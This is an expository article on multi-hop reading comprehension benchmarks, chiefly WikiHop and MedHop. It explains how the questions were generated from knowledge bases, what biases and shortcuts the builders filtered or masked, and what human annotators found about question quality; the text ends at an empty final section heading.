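# Multi-hop reading comprehension across documents: what WikiHop, MedHop and similar tests measure

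## What a multi-hop question across documents asks

Multi-hop reading comprehension is a task in natural language processing in which a program receives a question and several short texts, and has to combine facts from at least two of them to find the answer. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel released two collections of such questions in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017; journal version May 2018). WikiHop takes its texts from Wikipedia, and MedHop takes them from the abstracts of medical research papers. They created the collections partly because the evidence that two drugs interact may lie in separate publications about the proteins the drugs affect, and a search for a single sentence containing the answer will miss it.

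### The Hanging Gardens of Mumbai

Welbl and colleagues explain the task by asking which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The program gets the opening paragraphs of several Wikipedia articles, three of which matter here.

One passage describes the terraced gardens in Mumbai, also known as Pherozeshah Mehta Gardens, which have sunset views over the Arabian Sea. It doesn't mention a country, but it gives the reader two leads, Mumbai and the Arabian Sea, each of which has its own passage.

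The Mumbai passage describes the city as the capital of the state of Maharashtra and the most populous city in India. The gardens are in Mumbai and Mumbai is in India, so the answer is India. The Arabian Sea passage lists the coasts around the water: Pakistan and Iran to the north, Somalia and the Arabian Peninsula to the west, India to the east. The right answer is in there too, but a reader who came this way now has four countries and no obvious means of choosing. (A very alert one might reason that a sunset over the sea puts the gardens on its eastern shore. This is presumably not the intended route.)

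The question is a *query triple*, (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), made up of a subject, a relation and a blank. The passages are called *support documents*, though many of them don't help answer the question. The *candidates* are the listed possible answers, which here include Iran, India, Pakistan and Somalia. A *hop* is a step from one passage to another through something both mention, called the *bridge entity*, which here is Mumbai. The passages on the path from the subject to the correct answer form the *gold chain*.

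Researchers use "hop" in different ways. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the definition ambiguous because a hop may be a move between documents or between sections of one long document. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines the number of hops as the number of texts a question requires, regardless of the number of inferences. The gardens question is a "two-hop question" by that definition, although the reader moves between passages only once.

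WikiHop's gold chains contain at most three passages. For example, to find the citizenship of Louis-Philippe Fiset, the reader starts with a passage that describes him as a physician and politician in the Mauricie area. A second passage describes Mauricie as a region of Quebec, and a third, about La Mauricie National Park, places the region in Canada.

MedHop questions have the same structure but harder vocabulary. One question is which drug interacts with leuprolide. In one abstract, the protein progonadoliberin-1 blocks an effect of the kind leuprolide produces. In another, the drug triptorelin acts strongly on the same protein, so triptorelin is the answer and the protein is the bridge entity. The other candidate, urofollitropin, appears in an abstract with a receptor that is also mentioned in the leuprolide text, but nothing in the passages indicates that urofollitropin interacts with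 leuprolide.

### The task in symbols

A model receives a query $q = (s, r, ?)$, a set of support documents $S_q$ and a set of candidate answers $C_q$, all of which appear in the documents. It must pick the correct answer $a^* \in C_q$. Some queries, such as one asking for a person's parent, can have several true answers, but Welbl and colleagues include only one of them among the candidates.

The documents come in random order and without metadata. In the copy hosted on Hugging Face, each record has five fields: the query, the support documents, the candidates, the answer and an identifier. No field marks the gold chain, so the training signal covers only whether a model's answer is right, not how the model should have reached it.

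This definition does not mention hops. They come from the procedure for making the questions, which follows links between documents from the subject to the answer and collects passages along the way. Mavi and colleagues do include a multi-hop requirement in their general definition, which requires a set of more than one passage that together entail the answer. This condition is weaker than intended, because if one passage is enough to answer a question, that passage plus any other also satisfies it. The task needs questions that no single passage can answer.

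### What earlier tests asked

Most large reading tests of the time did not require readers to combine information across documents. For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), paid workers read a paragraph of Wikipedia, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. This produced 107,785 questions, each paired with the paragraph that answers it. To try to prevent simple word matching, the designers disabled copy and paste and reminded workers to use their own words. Even so, only 13.6% of the 192 questions they labelled by hand required the reader to put several sentences together. Their fairly simple statistical model picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and its main difficulty was finding the exact words within that sentence. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) later judged in *HotpotQA* that most SQuAD questions can be answered by matching the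 question with a single sentence.

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) discuss an example in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* that shows how little it can take to answer a question. The question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists two palaces and the church, each with dates in brackets. A program that looks for a date close to the words "St. Kazimierz Church" gets the answer without understanding anything about building.

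The same researchers gave a neural network one extra piece of information about each word of the passage: 1 if the word also occurs in the question, 0 if it does not. The share of SQuAD questions it answered exactly right rose from 48.7% to 62.3%. Welbl and colleagues cite this relative gain of 27.9% as a sign that existing tests reward matching between question and text.

This gain is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Without the extra feature, the network had to process the passage with no knowledge of the question, and Weissenborn and colleagues themselves attribute the size of the gain to this handicap. Their manual check is better evidence. Of 50 questions that their finished system had answered correctly, 44 could be answered just by picking the right type of answer near the question's words.

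That strategy is *lookup*, which means finding the passage that best matches the question and reading the answer off it. Lookup fails on the gardens question because the passage that best matches "Hanging Gardens of Mumbai" is about the gardens and doesn't name a country. *Navigation* means using what one has already read to choose the next passage. Here, reading the gardens passage gives the reader a reason to open the Mumbai passage.

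### Why spread-out answers might test navigation

Welbl and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed from their design choices:

1. No single passage states the answer.
2. The passages mention several candidates of the right type.
3. Nothing marks the passages that matter.
4. Therefore, a model that reliably picks the correct candidate has found its way from the subject to the answer through the passages in between.

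The conclusion is only as good as the premises, and all three take some work to make true.

In a multi-hop question, **no single passage is supposed to state the answer**. WikiHop excludes questions whose answer appears explicitly in the subject's own article, which removes the clearest violations, but a passage can still strongly hint at the answer. One WikiHop question asks for the sport of Raik Dittrich, whose passage describes him as a retired East German biathlete. The gold chain continues to his sports club, whose passage lists biathlon, bobsleigh, luge, mountain biking and skeleton. The first passage alone is therefore a better guide to the answer than the club's passage alone.

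Together, the passages must also establish the answer, and they do not always do so. For example, the gold chain for the genre of the film *The Big Broadcast of 1937* runs through one of its actresses to a different film, *The Big Broadcast of 1938*, which is a musical film. That does not establish the genre of the 1937 film. The better evidence is in the first passage, which describes the 1937 film as a "musical comedy".

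Then there is memory. Anyone who knows where Mumbai is can answer the gardens question with no passages at all. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, turned this worry into a condition that a question has to meet. They break a question into sub-questions $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ with answers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, where a later sub-question mentions an earlier answer. For a strong model $M$ and passages $C$, they require:

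$$M(q_i^{m_j}; C) \neq a_i \quad \text{and} \quad M(q_i; \emptyset) \neq a_i$$

The left half covers every sub-question $q_i$ that depends on an earlier answer $a_j$. With $a_j$ blanked out, the model should fail to answer $q_i$ even when given all the passages. The right half covers every sub-question and requires that the model fail to answer it without the passages.

For the gardens, the sub-questions are "Which city are the gardens in?" and "Which country is Mumbai in?" With the city blanked out, the second becomes "Which country is ___ in?", which can't be answered when the passages mention four countries, so the example meets this part of the condition. But any current language model can answer "Which country is Mumbai in?" from memory, and the answer to the other sub-question is in the gardens' name. The field's standard example of a multi-hop question therefore fails the right half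 of the condition.

The requirement that **several candidates have the right type** is meant to prevent a different shortcut. If the passages mentioned only one country, a model could pick it simply because the answer must be a country. Welbl and colleagues therefore include passages that lead to *type-consistent* wrong answers, meaning wrong answers of the right kind. Trivedi and colleagues describe a question from another dataset whose passages lack such answers. The question is, in effect, which famous satirical novel was written by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The reader should first work out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. But the passages mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so the reader can answer without identifying Vonnegut.

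They also calculate when skipping steps gives a model a higher score. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Doing all $k$ steps succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, while jumping straight to the end succeeds with probability up to $r$, however long the chain is. With $p = 0.8$ and four steps, doing every step succeeds at most about 41% of the time, so if jumping works half the time, training on the scores favors jumping. The test needs $r < p^k$, which is harder to achieve with longer chains.

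A list of rival countries lowers $r$ only if the rivals are plausible answers. Even a long list leaves few plausible answers if one candidate is usually right regardless of the question, or if the wording near the others reveals that they are wrong.

Ensuring that **nothing marks the passages that matter** takes more than leaving out the labels and shuffling the order. The passage about the subject is nearly always easy to spot because it contains the subject's name, so the first step of a WikiHop question is ordinary lookup. Navigation can start only after that, and only if the later passages on the gold chain don't stand out, either by their wording or because a particular passage tends to appear whenever a particular answer is correct. Such a giveaway is a *shortcut*, a cue that yields the correct answer without the intended chain. Mavi and colleagues count several studies that trace a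 significant part of models' accuracy on multi-hop tests to shortcuts.

Even if all three premises hold, "navigation" here means only choosing a path within a given set of passages. WikiHop supplies every passage at the start. An average question has about 14 of them at around 100 words or word-pieces each, so the whole set is shorter than many magazine articles. A model can take in everything at once, or start from the candidate answers and work backwards to the subject. Searching a large collection for the next document is a different task, which Mavi and colleagues call the open-domain setting.

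### Datasets that label more of the route

Three later datasets ask similar questions and record more about how to answer them. None comes with a list of candidates like WikiHop's.

Crowd workers wrote the 112,779 questions in **HotpotQA**, each from a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs. In one version the model gets those two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, and in another it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues had the workers mark the sentences they relied on, so a model's choice of evidence can be scored separately from its answer. They also introduced the term "bridge entity" for what the reader has to identify first, such as Thom Yorke in a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born.

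In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated the 192,606 questions in **2WikiMultiHopQA** from templates. Each question comes with ten paragraphs. The dataset labels the supporting sentences and also gives the reasoning path as a set of fact triples. For a question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, one triple links the 7th Earl to his father, the 6th Earl, and another links the 6th Earl to his father, the 5th Earl.

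**MuSiQue** has about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. Trivedi and colleagues composed them from existing single-step questions, after using trained models to filter out pairs that failed their tests. Each question comes with its sub-questions, the intermediate answers and 20 paragraphs, with the supporting ones marked. The distractors come from the same pool as the supporting paragraphs of other questions, which makes them harder to spot.

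All three are still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 HotpotQA questions, *ConRAG* (2026) uses the other two datasets, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates on all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set.

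## How WikiHop and MedHop were built

Welbl and colleagues generated the questions in WikiHop and MedHop with a program that takes a fact from a database, hides part of it and gathers documents connecting the rest of the fact to the hidden part. This is a form of *distant supervision*, which takes labels from a database on the assumption that the linked text supports them. It produces many questions with little human effort, but nobody checks whether the documents support the answer while the questions are being generated.

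### The procedure

The program needs a collection of documents and a knowledge base, which is a database of facts written as (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. One fact is (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). The program then works through five steps.

1. **Hide the object.** The fact becomes the query (s, r, ?), and o becomes the correct answer $a^*$.
2. **Link documents and entities.** The program builds a two-sided graph, with documents on one side and the entities from the knowledge base on the other. Links run only between the two sides. A document links to entities it mentions, and entities link back to documents under rules that differ between WikiHop and MedHop.
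3. **Choose the end points.** These are all the entities of the right type to answer the query. The program takes an entity to be of the right type if it is the object of r in any fact in the knowledge base. If the knowledge base lists other true answers to the same query, the program removes them, which leaves one correct end point.
4. **Search outward from s.** The search is *breadth-first*, so it visits everything one link away before anything two links away, and so on up to a maximum distance.
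5. **Keep what led somewhere.** The end points that the search reached become the candidates $C_q$, and the documents on the way to them become the support documents $S_q$. If the search did not reach $a^*$, the program throws the question away.

Steps 3 to 5 are short in symbols. Let $K$ be the knowledge base and $R(s)$ the set of entities that the search reaches from $s$. The end points and the candidates are then:

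$$E_q = \{o' : (s', r, o') \in K \text{ for some } s'\} \setminus \{o' \neq a^* : (s, r, o') \in K\}$$

$$C_q = E_q \cap R(s)$$

The question survives only if $a^* \in R(s)$.

The subtraction in the first formula relies on the *closed-world assumption* that any fact missing from the knowledge base is false. Without it, the program could not distinguish a wrong candidate from a right one that nobody had entered yet.

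The documents contain chains linking the subject to every candidate, including the wrong ones, so a model can't find the answer by checking which candidates are connected to the subject.

### An invented example

Suppose the knowledge base contains the fact (Low Tide, record label, Pellow Records), where *Low Tide* is an album. Other facts in it have Northgate Records, Quill Music and Sunder Records as record labels, so there are four end points. The collection has five articles:

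| Article | Text |
|---|---|
| Low Tide | *Low Tide* is the second album by the Harbour Lamps. Ines Corrow produced it at Gull Studios. |
| The Harbour Lamps | The Harbour Lamps are a folk band with a contract at Pellow Records. |
| Ines Corrow | Ines Corrow is a producer at Northgate Records who discovered the singer Tam Birrell. |
| Gull Studios | Gull Studios is a recording studio in a former chapel. |
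| Tam Birrell | Tam Birrell is a singer whose albums appear on Quill Music. |

In this example, as in WikiHop, an entity links only to the article about it. The search therefore goes from the album to its article, which mentions the band, the producer and the studio, and then continues to their three articles. The band's article mentions Pellow Records and the producer's mentions Northgate Records, both of which are end points. The studio's article does not lead to an end point.

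The producer's article also mentions Tam Birrell, whose article mentions Quill Music. That is the third article on this path, so the search ends there if the limit is three.

The candidates are Pellow Records, Northgate Records and Quill Music. Sunder Records is of the right type, but it is not a candidate because no path leads to it. The support documents are all the articles except the one about the studio. The gold chain consists of the album's article and the band's article, and the band is the bridge entity.

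To answer this question correctly, a reader has to judge that an album is more likely to come out on the band's label than on the label where its producer works. The graph has no information about this, because it only links documents to the entities they mention. The relation "record label" affects only the choice of end points.

### WikiHop: following links in Wikipedia

WikiHop's facts come from Wikidata, a collaborative knowledge base linked to Wikipedia. Welbl and colleagues took them from an existing reading test, *WikiReading* (Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues, 2016), which pairs Wikidata facts with the Wikipedia article about each fact's subject. Models must predict the fact's object from the article. The test has more than 18 million examples covering 867 relations.

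The answer appears word for word in the article in only 45.6% of the examples. In many of the others, a model can still infer it. For example, the article on the Folkart Towers places them in "the Turkish city of Izmir", so the country is Turkey. Welbl and colleagues saw a use for the examples without a stated answer because they noticed that the linked articles often state it and also mention plausible wrong answers.

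They therefore removed every example whose answer appears in the subject's own article and ran the procedure on the rest. They used only the first paragraph of each article, where relevant information is more likely to be. An article links to all the entities it mentions, and an entity links only to its own article, so the search is like clicking from one Wikipedia page to the next. Every path begins with the subject's article because the subject has no other link. As end points, they used all the answers that WikiReading's training examples give for the same relation.

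A chain can contain at most three documents. Welbl and colleagues also discarded questions with more than 64 support documents or more than 100 candidates, so that models of the time could process the rest. These two limits removed about 1% of the data.

Far more examples were lost elsewhere. WikiReading has about 16 million training examples, so roughly 8.7 million of them should lack the answer in the subject's article. WikiHop had only 527,773 training questions, about 6% of that number, before the bias filtering described below. Welbl and colleagues do not break down this loss, but presumably the search usually failed to reach the correct answer within three opening paragraphs. If so, WikiHop is a sample of the facts that can be reached through Wikipedia's links, which may differ a good deal from the facts that people need several documents to work out.

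### MedHop: following proteins through research abstracts

MedHop has a single relation, "interacts with", between two drugs. The facts come from DrugBank, a database of drugs and their effects. The documents are abstracts from the 2016 release of MEDLINE, an index of biomedical research papers. The entities in the graph are the drugs in DrugBank and the human proteins in Swiss-Prot, a protein database.

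The proteins serve as bridges, because Welbl and colleagues start from the view that drugs interact through chains of proteins that affect each other.

WikiHop's link rules do not carry over, since MEDLINE has no single page about each drug. MedHop has three rules of its own:

- **From an abstract to a protein:** an abstract links to every protein it mentions.
- **Between an abstract and a drug:** the two link in both directions if the abstract mentions the drug and also a protein that DrugBank lists as the drug's target, meaning a protein the drug acts on.
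- **From a protein to an abstract:** a protein links to an abstract that mentions it only if the abstract also mentions a second protein that interacts with the first according to Reactome, a database of biological pathways.

The second and third rules make MedHop's links stricter than WikiHop's. An abstract that mentions a drug but none of its targets gets no link to the drug. Welbl and colleagues preferred missing some real connections to including many meaningless ones.

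In the question about leuprolide, the search first reaches an abstract that also mentions the drug's target, the receptor for gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH), a hormone that helps regulate reproduction. The search then follows progonadoliberin-1 to the correct answer, triptorelin, and the receptor to the wrong one, urofollitropin.

The path exists, but the text along it is wrong. In MedHop's version of the first abstract, progonadoliberin-1 blocks the receptor. In the original study, *Activation of gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptors induces a long-term enhancement* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 1999), the blocker was a synthetic compound made by chemically modifying the hormone. The compound's name ends in "LHRH", another name for GnRH.

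MedHop counts any exact match with a known protein name as a mention of that protein. The program apparently matched the last part of the compound's name and replaced it with "progonadoliberin-1", a name for the natural hormone's protein. This reverses the meaning, because the text now implies that the natural hormone blocks its own receptor, which it actually activates. Leuprolide works by imitating the hormone, and DrugBank's *Leuprolide* entry calls the drug a "superagonist", a very strong activator.

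One bad substitution doesn't show how common such errors are. But Welbl and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the dataset, and nothing in the procedure would have caught the error.

MedHop's graph is also orders of magnitude denser than WikiHop's, so a search can reach far more abstracts than models of the time could read. Welbl and colleagues therefore kept only some of the documents from each search. They first included the abstracts that connect the query drug to the correct answer, then added abstracts connecting wrong candidates, one after another, up to a limit of 64 documents. They gave every candidate the same number of paths, because a model might otherwise have guessed the answer from how well connected each drug was. Most MedHop questions have exactly nine candidates because the document limit left no room for more.

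### Frequent answers and telltale documents

Automatically collected questions reflect any biases in their sources. Welbl and colleagues found two such biases in WikiHop and filtered the dataset to reduce them.

The first bias is that some answers are right far more often than others. Hewlett and colleagues report that the answer "human" accounts for almost 7% of WikiReading. The United States is the answer to most questions that ask for a country, so a model could do well on those by always choosing it. Welbl and colleagues removed questions until no answer made up more than 0.1% of WikiHop, and left out articles about the United States. In a training set of the final size, 0.1% is about 44 questions.

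The second bias arises from the search itself. Many Wikipedia articles link to the same few articles, whose presence can reveal the answer. An article about a British politician or football ground is likely to lead to the article on London, so if that article is among the documents for a question that asks for a country, the answer is probably the United Kingdom. If the documents include the article on FIFA, the answer is probably association football. The article on the biological term "species" appeared with the answer "taxon" in 40,141 training questions. The most frequent pair was the article on U.S. states with the answer "United States of America", which occurred in 68,233 questions, or 12.9% of the unfiltered training set.

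To measure this, Welbl and colleagues counted, for each document $d$ and candidate $c$, the training questions in which $d$ is among the support documents and $c$ is the correct answer. They call this count $\text{cooccurrence}(d, c)$. They then built a very simple model, *Document-cue*, which picks the candidate with the highest count for any of the documents present:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{c \in C_q} \; \max_{d \in S_q} \; \text{cooccurrence}(d, c)$$

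This model checks only which documents are present, without reading their text or the question. It still answered 74.6% of the questions correctly on the unfiltered dataset, so a similar score from another model would not have been evidence that it could navigate between documents.

The remedy was to discard every question with at least one document-candidate pair whose count is above 20. Welbl and colleagues compared three simple methods before and after both filters:

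| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document-cue | 74.6% | 36.7% |
| Most frequent answer for the relation | 41.2% | 38.8% |
| TF-IDF keyword search | 43.8% | 25.6% |
| Training questions | 527,773 | 43,738 |

TF-IDF is a standard measure of how well a document matches a set of search words, with more weight on rare words. The method searches the documents for the query together with each candidate in turn, and picks the candidate with the best match in a single document. Its drop is harder to interpret than Document-cue's because the filters did not target keyword matches and the comparison does not include random guessing. Part of the drop may reflect longer lists of candidates in the questions that remained.

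The filters clearly made Document-cue less accurate, but on the finished dataset it is still about three times as accurate as random guessing. A document that has accompanied the same correct answer 15 times passes the filter and is still a useful clue.

Choosing the most frequent answer remained almost as accurate despite the cap, probably because the cap limits an answer's share of the whole dataset, while a model chooses only from a list of candidates. An answer that was correct 40 times in training is still the most frequent candidate if the others on the list were correct only once or twice.

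These measures removed about 92% of the training questions. Filtering also favors questions that don't involve Wikipedia's most heavily linked articles, and the cap favors relations with many possible answers. In WikiReading, about 7% of training examples are about a person's sex or gender, a relation with few possible answers. That relation isn't among WikiHop's 25 most common, though earlier steps may also be part of the reason.

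### Masking the candidates

MedHop has similar problems. Aspirin interacts with 743 drugs in the version of DrugBank that Welbl and colleagues used, and isotretinoin with only 34, so aspirin is a much better guess for a model that knows nothing about the query drug. But MedHop has only 1,620 training questions, and removing 92% of them would leave about 130.

Welbl and colleagues instead made a *masked version*, which replaces every candidate's name with a placeholder wherever it occurs. For each question, the program assigns placeholders at random from a set of 100. In the gardens question, India might become placeholder 7, so that the Mumbai passage describes the most populous city in placeholder 7. Placeholder 7 stands for India throughout that question, but may stand for Pakistan or a sport in the next.

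Masking gives the same answer a different placeholder each time, so a model can't benefit from knowing which answers are common. The model also can't learn to link a telltale document, such as the London article, to a particular answer, even if the document is still there. On MedHop, the accuracy of choosing the most frequent answer falls from 58.4% to 10.4% with masking, which is below random guessing. WikiHop also has a masked version.

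Masking also makes memorized facts less useful, though they can still help. A model may have learned that Mumbai is in India, but it still has to identify which placeholder stands for India. This is easiest to do from the Mumbai passage. The Arabian Sea passage might also be enough for a model that has learned the region's geography and can match the coasts to the placeholders.

Masking names sometimes removes information that the reader needs. In the question about the biathlete Raik Dittrich, the passage on his club lists five sports. If all five are candidates, the masked text lists five placeholders, and a reader cannot tell which one is biathlon. Masking removes the shortcut from "biathlete" to "biathlon", which was the only good evidence in the passages.

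### The finished datasets

The per-question and per-document figures below are for the training sets, with medians in brackets. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | WikiHop | MedHop |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 43,738 | 1,620 |
| Development questions | 5,129 | 342 |
| Test questions | 2,451 | 546 |
| Total | 51,318 | 2,508 |
| Relations | 277 | 1 |
| Candidates per question | 19.8 (14) | 8.9 (9) |
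| Documents per question | 13.7 (11) | 36.4 (29) |
| Tokens per document | 100.4 (91) | 253.9 (264) |

WikiHop is the larger and more varied dataset, although its 25 most common relations make up almost 73% of it. The most common are the kind of thing the subject is (10.7%), the administrative area it is in (9.5%) and a person's occupation (7.3%). Country questions like the one about the gardens make up only 1.7%.

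MedHop has few questions, but each takes much more reading than a WikiHop question. Multiplying the average number of documents per question by the average number of tokens per document gives about 9,000 tokens per question for MedHop and about 1,400 for WikiHop. MedHop questions also have an average of 59.8 different document paths, compared with 19.5 for WikiHop.

The two datasets share the name QAngaroo. The license of the archived release, *QAngaroo (MedHop + WikiHop)* (2018), allows anyone to reuse and adapt it. The copy on Hugging Face has masked and unmasked versions of both datasets, but only the training and development questions. Scores computed from that copy are therefore development scores and are not directly comparable with the test scores that Welbl and colleagues report.

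### What a path guarantees

The procedure used to build both datasets guarantees that a path of documents links each question's subject to its correct answer. It also rules out the most obvious lookups, since in WikiHop the subject's own article does not state the answer, and in MedHop no abstract mentions both drugs of an interacting pair.

However, a reader may not need the path to answer the question. WikiHop checks only the subject's own article, so another article may mention the subject and the answer together. If the article on the Harbour Lamps said that the band released *Low Tide* on Pellow Records, that article alone would answer the question.

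This happens in one of the examples that Welbl and colleagues print. The question is which office was contested in the 1936 Minnesota gubernatorial election, and the answer is governor. The gold chain goes from the election's article to the article on the winner, Elmer Austin Benson. But Benson's article describes him as the 24th governor of Minnesota and mentions that he won the 1936 gubernatorial election, so the election's article adds nothing. (Someone who knows what "gubernatorial" means doesn't need Benson either.)

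A path also doesn't show that the text supports the answer, as in the earlier question about *The Big Broadcast of 1937*. The gap is subtler in a question that asks what CMOS is a subclass of, with the answer "semiconductor device". The first passage describes CMOS as a technology for building integrated circuits that uses certain transistors, and the second describes a transistor as a semiconductor device. Together they establish that CMOS *uses* semiconductor devices, not that it is a subclass of them. Welbl and colleagues later showed chains like these to human annotators. In about a quarter of the cases where the annotators reached a clear majority, that majority judged that the fact did not follow.

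MedHop's stricter links only partly help with this. DrugBank's interactions include cases such as ibuprofen slowing the body's excretion of abacavir, an example that *The curse and blessing of abundance* (Udrescu, Ardelean and Udrescu, 2023) takes from the database. A chain of proteins may well connect two such drugs in the literature but have nothing to do with why they interact.

The wrong candidates are guaranteed to be wrong only if the database is complete. Suppose Northgate Records released *Low Tide* abroad, but nobody entered this in Wikidata. The program would then list Northgate as a wrong candidate, and a model that chose it for good reasons would be marked wrong.

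DrugBank's list of drug interactions was very far from complete. Udrescu and colleagues counted the interactions between approved drugs in successive versions of DrugBank and found 12,089 in January 2011 and 1,252,028 in January 2022. Some of this growth comes from new drugs, but the share of possible pairs with a listed interaction also rose, from about 2% to about 13%. *DrugBank 6.0* (Knox, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 1,413,413 interactions, up from 365,984 in the previous major version in 2018.

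A typical MedHop question has eight candidates marked wrong. At the 2022 rate, about one in eight randomly chosen drugs would interact with the query drug. The number of MedHop's marked-wrong candidates that are actually right could be lower, because the program had already removed the interactions that DrugBank listed at the time. It could also be higher, because the program chose candidates that have a protein path to the query drug, and such drugs are probably more likely than random ones to interact with it.

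## What human readers found in the questions

A human reader has to judge whether the documents on a path support the answer, and whether one of them alone would have been enough. For WikiHop, Welbl and colleagues had an annotator study 100 questions closely and crowd workers make quicker judgments about many more. They also ran a smaller check on MedHop.

### A close reading of 100 questions

The 100 questions were a sample from WikiHop's development set, and the annotator had all the support documents for each one.

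| What the annotator found | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| One answer follows from several documents | 36% |
| One answer is likely, based on several documents | 9% |
| Several candidates are plausible | 15% |
| Several candidates are right at different levels of detail | 11% |
| One document is enough | 9% |
| The answer does not follow from the documents | 12% |
| Wikidata and Wikipedia disagree | 8% |

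Only the questions in the first two rows, 45% of the sample, are the kind WikiHop was supposed to consist of. Because the sample was only 100 questions, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower.

The last two rows show failures of distant supervision. Either the documents lack information the reader needs, or the database contradicts the encyclopedia, for instance about a person's date of birth. Welbl and colleagues note that earlier datasets built this way had a similar proportion of such failures.

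The 9% of questions that need only one document got past WikiHop's filter. One asks for the father of Louis Auguste. The answer is Louis XIV of France, and a single document mentions both men.

In the 11%, the candidates include correct answers at different levels of detail. One question, for example, asks which administrative area West Suffolk is in, and the candidates include both Suffolk and England. Both are correct, so a reader who understands every passage may still not know which one Wikidata lists.

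The wording of the relation sometimes shows which answer is correct. Jiang, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Explore, Propose, and Assemble*, discuss a question about the administrative area of the Polsterberg Pumphouse in Germany. According to the passages, the pumphouse is in the Upper Harz, which is in Lower Saxony. Only Lower Saxony is an administrative area, so a careful reader can choose correctly. The wording does not help a reader choose between Suffolk and England in this way.

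### When the obvious answer counts as wrong

In *Coarse-grain Fine-grain Coattention Network for Multi-evidence Question Answering*, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2019) examined 100 errors that their neural network made on WikiHop's development set. They blamed the model for 50 of them. Of the other 50 questions, 28 could not be answered from the documents and 22 had several correct answers.

The model got 33.6% of the development questions wrong. If half of these errors come from faulty questions, about 17% of the set is faulty. The real share is presumably higher, because a model will sometimes pick the marked answer on a faulty question too.

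One of the 22 asks what kind of thing Qilakitsoq is. Its own article begins by calling it an archaeological site in Greenland. The model answered "archaeological site", which was among the candidates, but the marked answer is "town". (The article does also call the place a settlement.)

The filter that makes lookup harder probably contributed to this. If Wikidata had listed Qilakitsoq as an archaeological site, the program would have discarded the question, because that answer appears in Qilakitsoq's own article. When a subject has two true answers, the filter tends to keep the question if Wikidata lists the less obvious one, so it favors labels that a careful reader would dispute.

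The same thing seems to have happened with a question about *The Beloved Vagabond*, a 1936 film. The question asks where the story takes place, and the marked answer is London. Zhong and colleagues class the question as unanswerable, but the marked answer is arguably wrong. According to the film's article, the story is set in nineteenth-century France, and France is one of the candidates. The article's link to London is Ealing Studios, where the film was made.

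Even some errors attributed to the model involve doubtful labels. One question asks for the country of citizenship of Jamie Burnett, a snooker player from Hamilton in South Lanarkshire. The model answered England, which is clearly wrong. The marked answer is Scotland, but the candidates also include the United Kingdom, which is the state that grants citizenship.

### What the crowd workers judged

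For the larger study, Welbl and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each question, the workers saw the complete fact, with the correct answer filled in, and the gold chain. They reported whether they already knew the fact, whether it followed from the texts, and whether establishing it took one document or several. Three workers judged each question, and the majority decided.

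Readers reached no clear majority on 9.5% of all questions. For the rest, the majority verdict was "follows" in 59.8% of cases, "likely" in 14.2% and "does not follow" in 25.9%. Of the questions judged "follows" or "likely", 55.9% needed several documents and 44.1% needed only one, according to the majority.

"Does not follow" means that the fact does not follow from the chain shown. The other documents may contain a better chain. *Exploiting Explicit Paths for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (2018) reports a small test of how much the choice of path matters, using 50 development questions that were labelled multi-hop and that the paper's model had answered correctly. Only 46% of randomly chosen paths to the correct answer made sense, meaning that the relations along the path really led to the answer.

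One question in that paper asks which province Zoo Lake is in. A path through Johannesburg works, because the lake is in Johannesburg and Johannesburg is the capital of Gauteng. Another path goes through South Africa to a passage about a ridge in Gauteng. This second path also ends at the right answer, but a lake in South Africa could be in any province.

The workers often disagreed with each other. Welbl and colleagues measured this with *Fleiss' kappa*, which compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

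$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The workers' kappa was 0.253 on whether the fact follows and 0.281 on whether it needs several documents. By a common convention, both values count as "fair" agreement.

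If individual votes split in about the same way as the majority verdicts, two workers would agree by chance on the first question about 44% of the time. A kappa of 0.253 then means they agreed a little under 60% of the time. By the same rough estimate, about half of the majority verdicts were two votes to one.

### Witold Cichy and the missing hop

The 44.1% surprised Welbl and colleagues because they had built the questions from chains of documents. They looked at the questions that the workers had marked as needing one document and found that many of those documents strongly hinted at the answer without stating it.

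One example is a question about the citizenship of Witold Cichy. The first document describes him as a Polish footballer born in Wodzisław Śląski. The second describes Wodzisław Śląski as a town in southern Poland. WikiHop's filter looks for the answer "Poland", which the first document doesn't contain, so the question counts as multi-hop. But anyone who knows that "Polish" refers to Poland can answer from the first document alone. The second document is also weaker evidence, since people born in a Polish town are not necessarily Polish citizens.

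The workers said they already knew the fact only 4.6% of the time, and Welbl and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge probably did not distort the other judgments much. This is reasonable for knowledge of the facts themselves, but a reader can know what "Polish" means without having heard of Witold Cichy, and readers use this more general knowledge in place of the hop between documents.

The number of hops a question needs therefore depends on the reader. A program that treats "Polish" and "Poland" as unrelated strings needs both documents, while a person needs only one. This may also explain some of the disagreement between workers, who had to decide how much background knowledge to assume.

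### How many questions need several documents?

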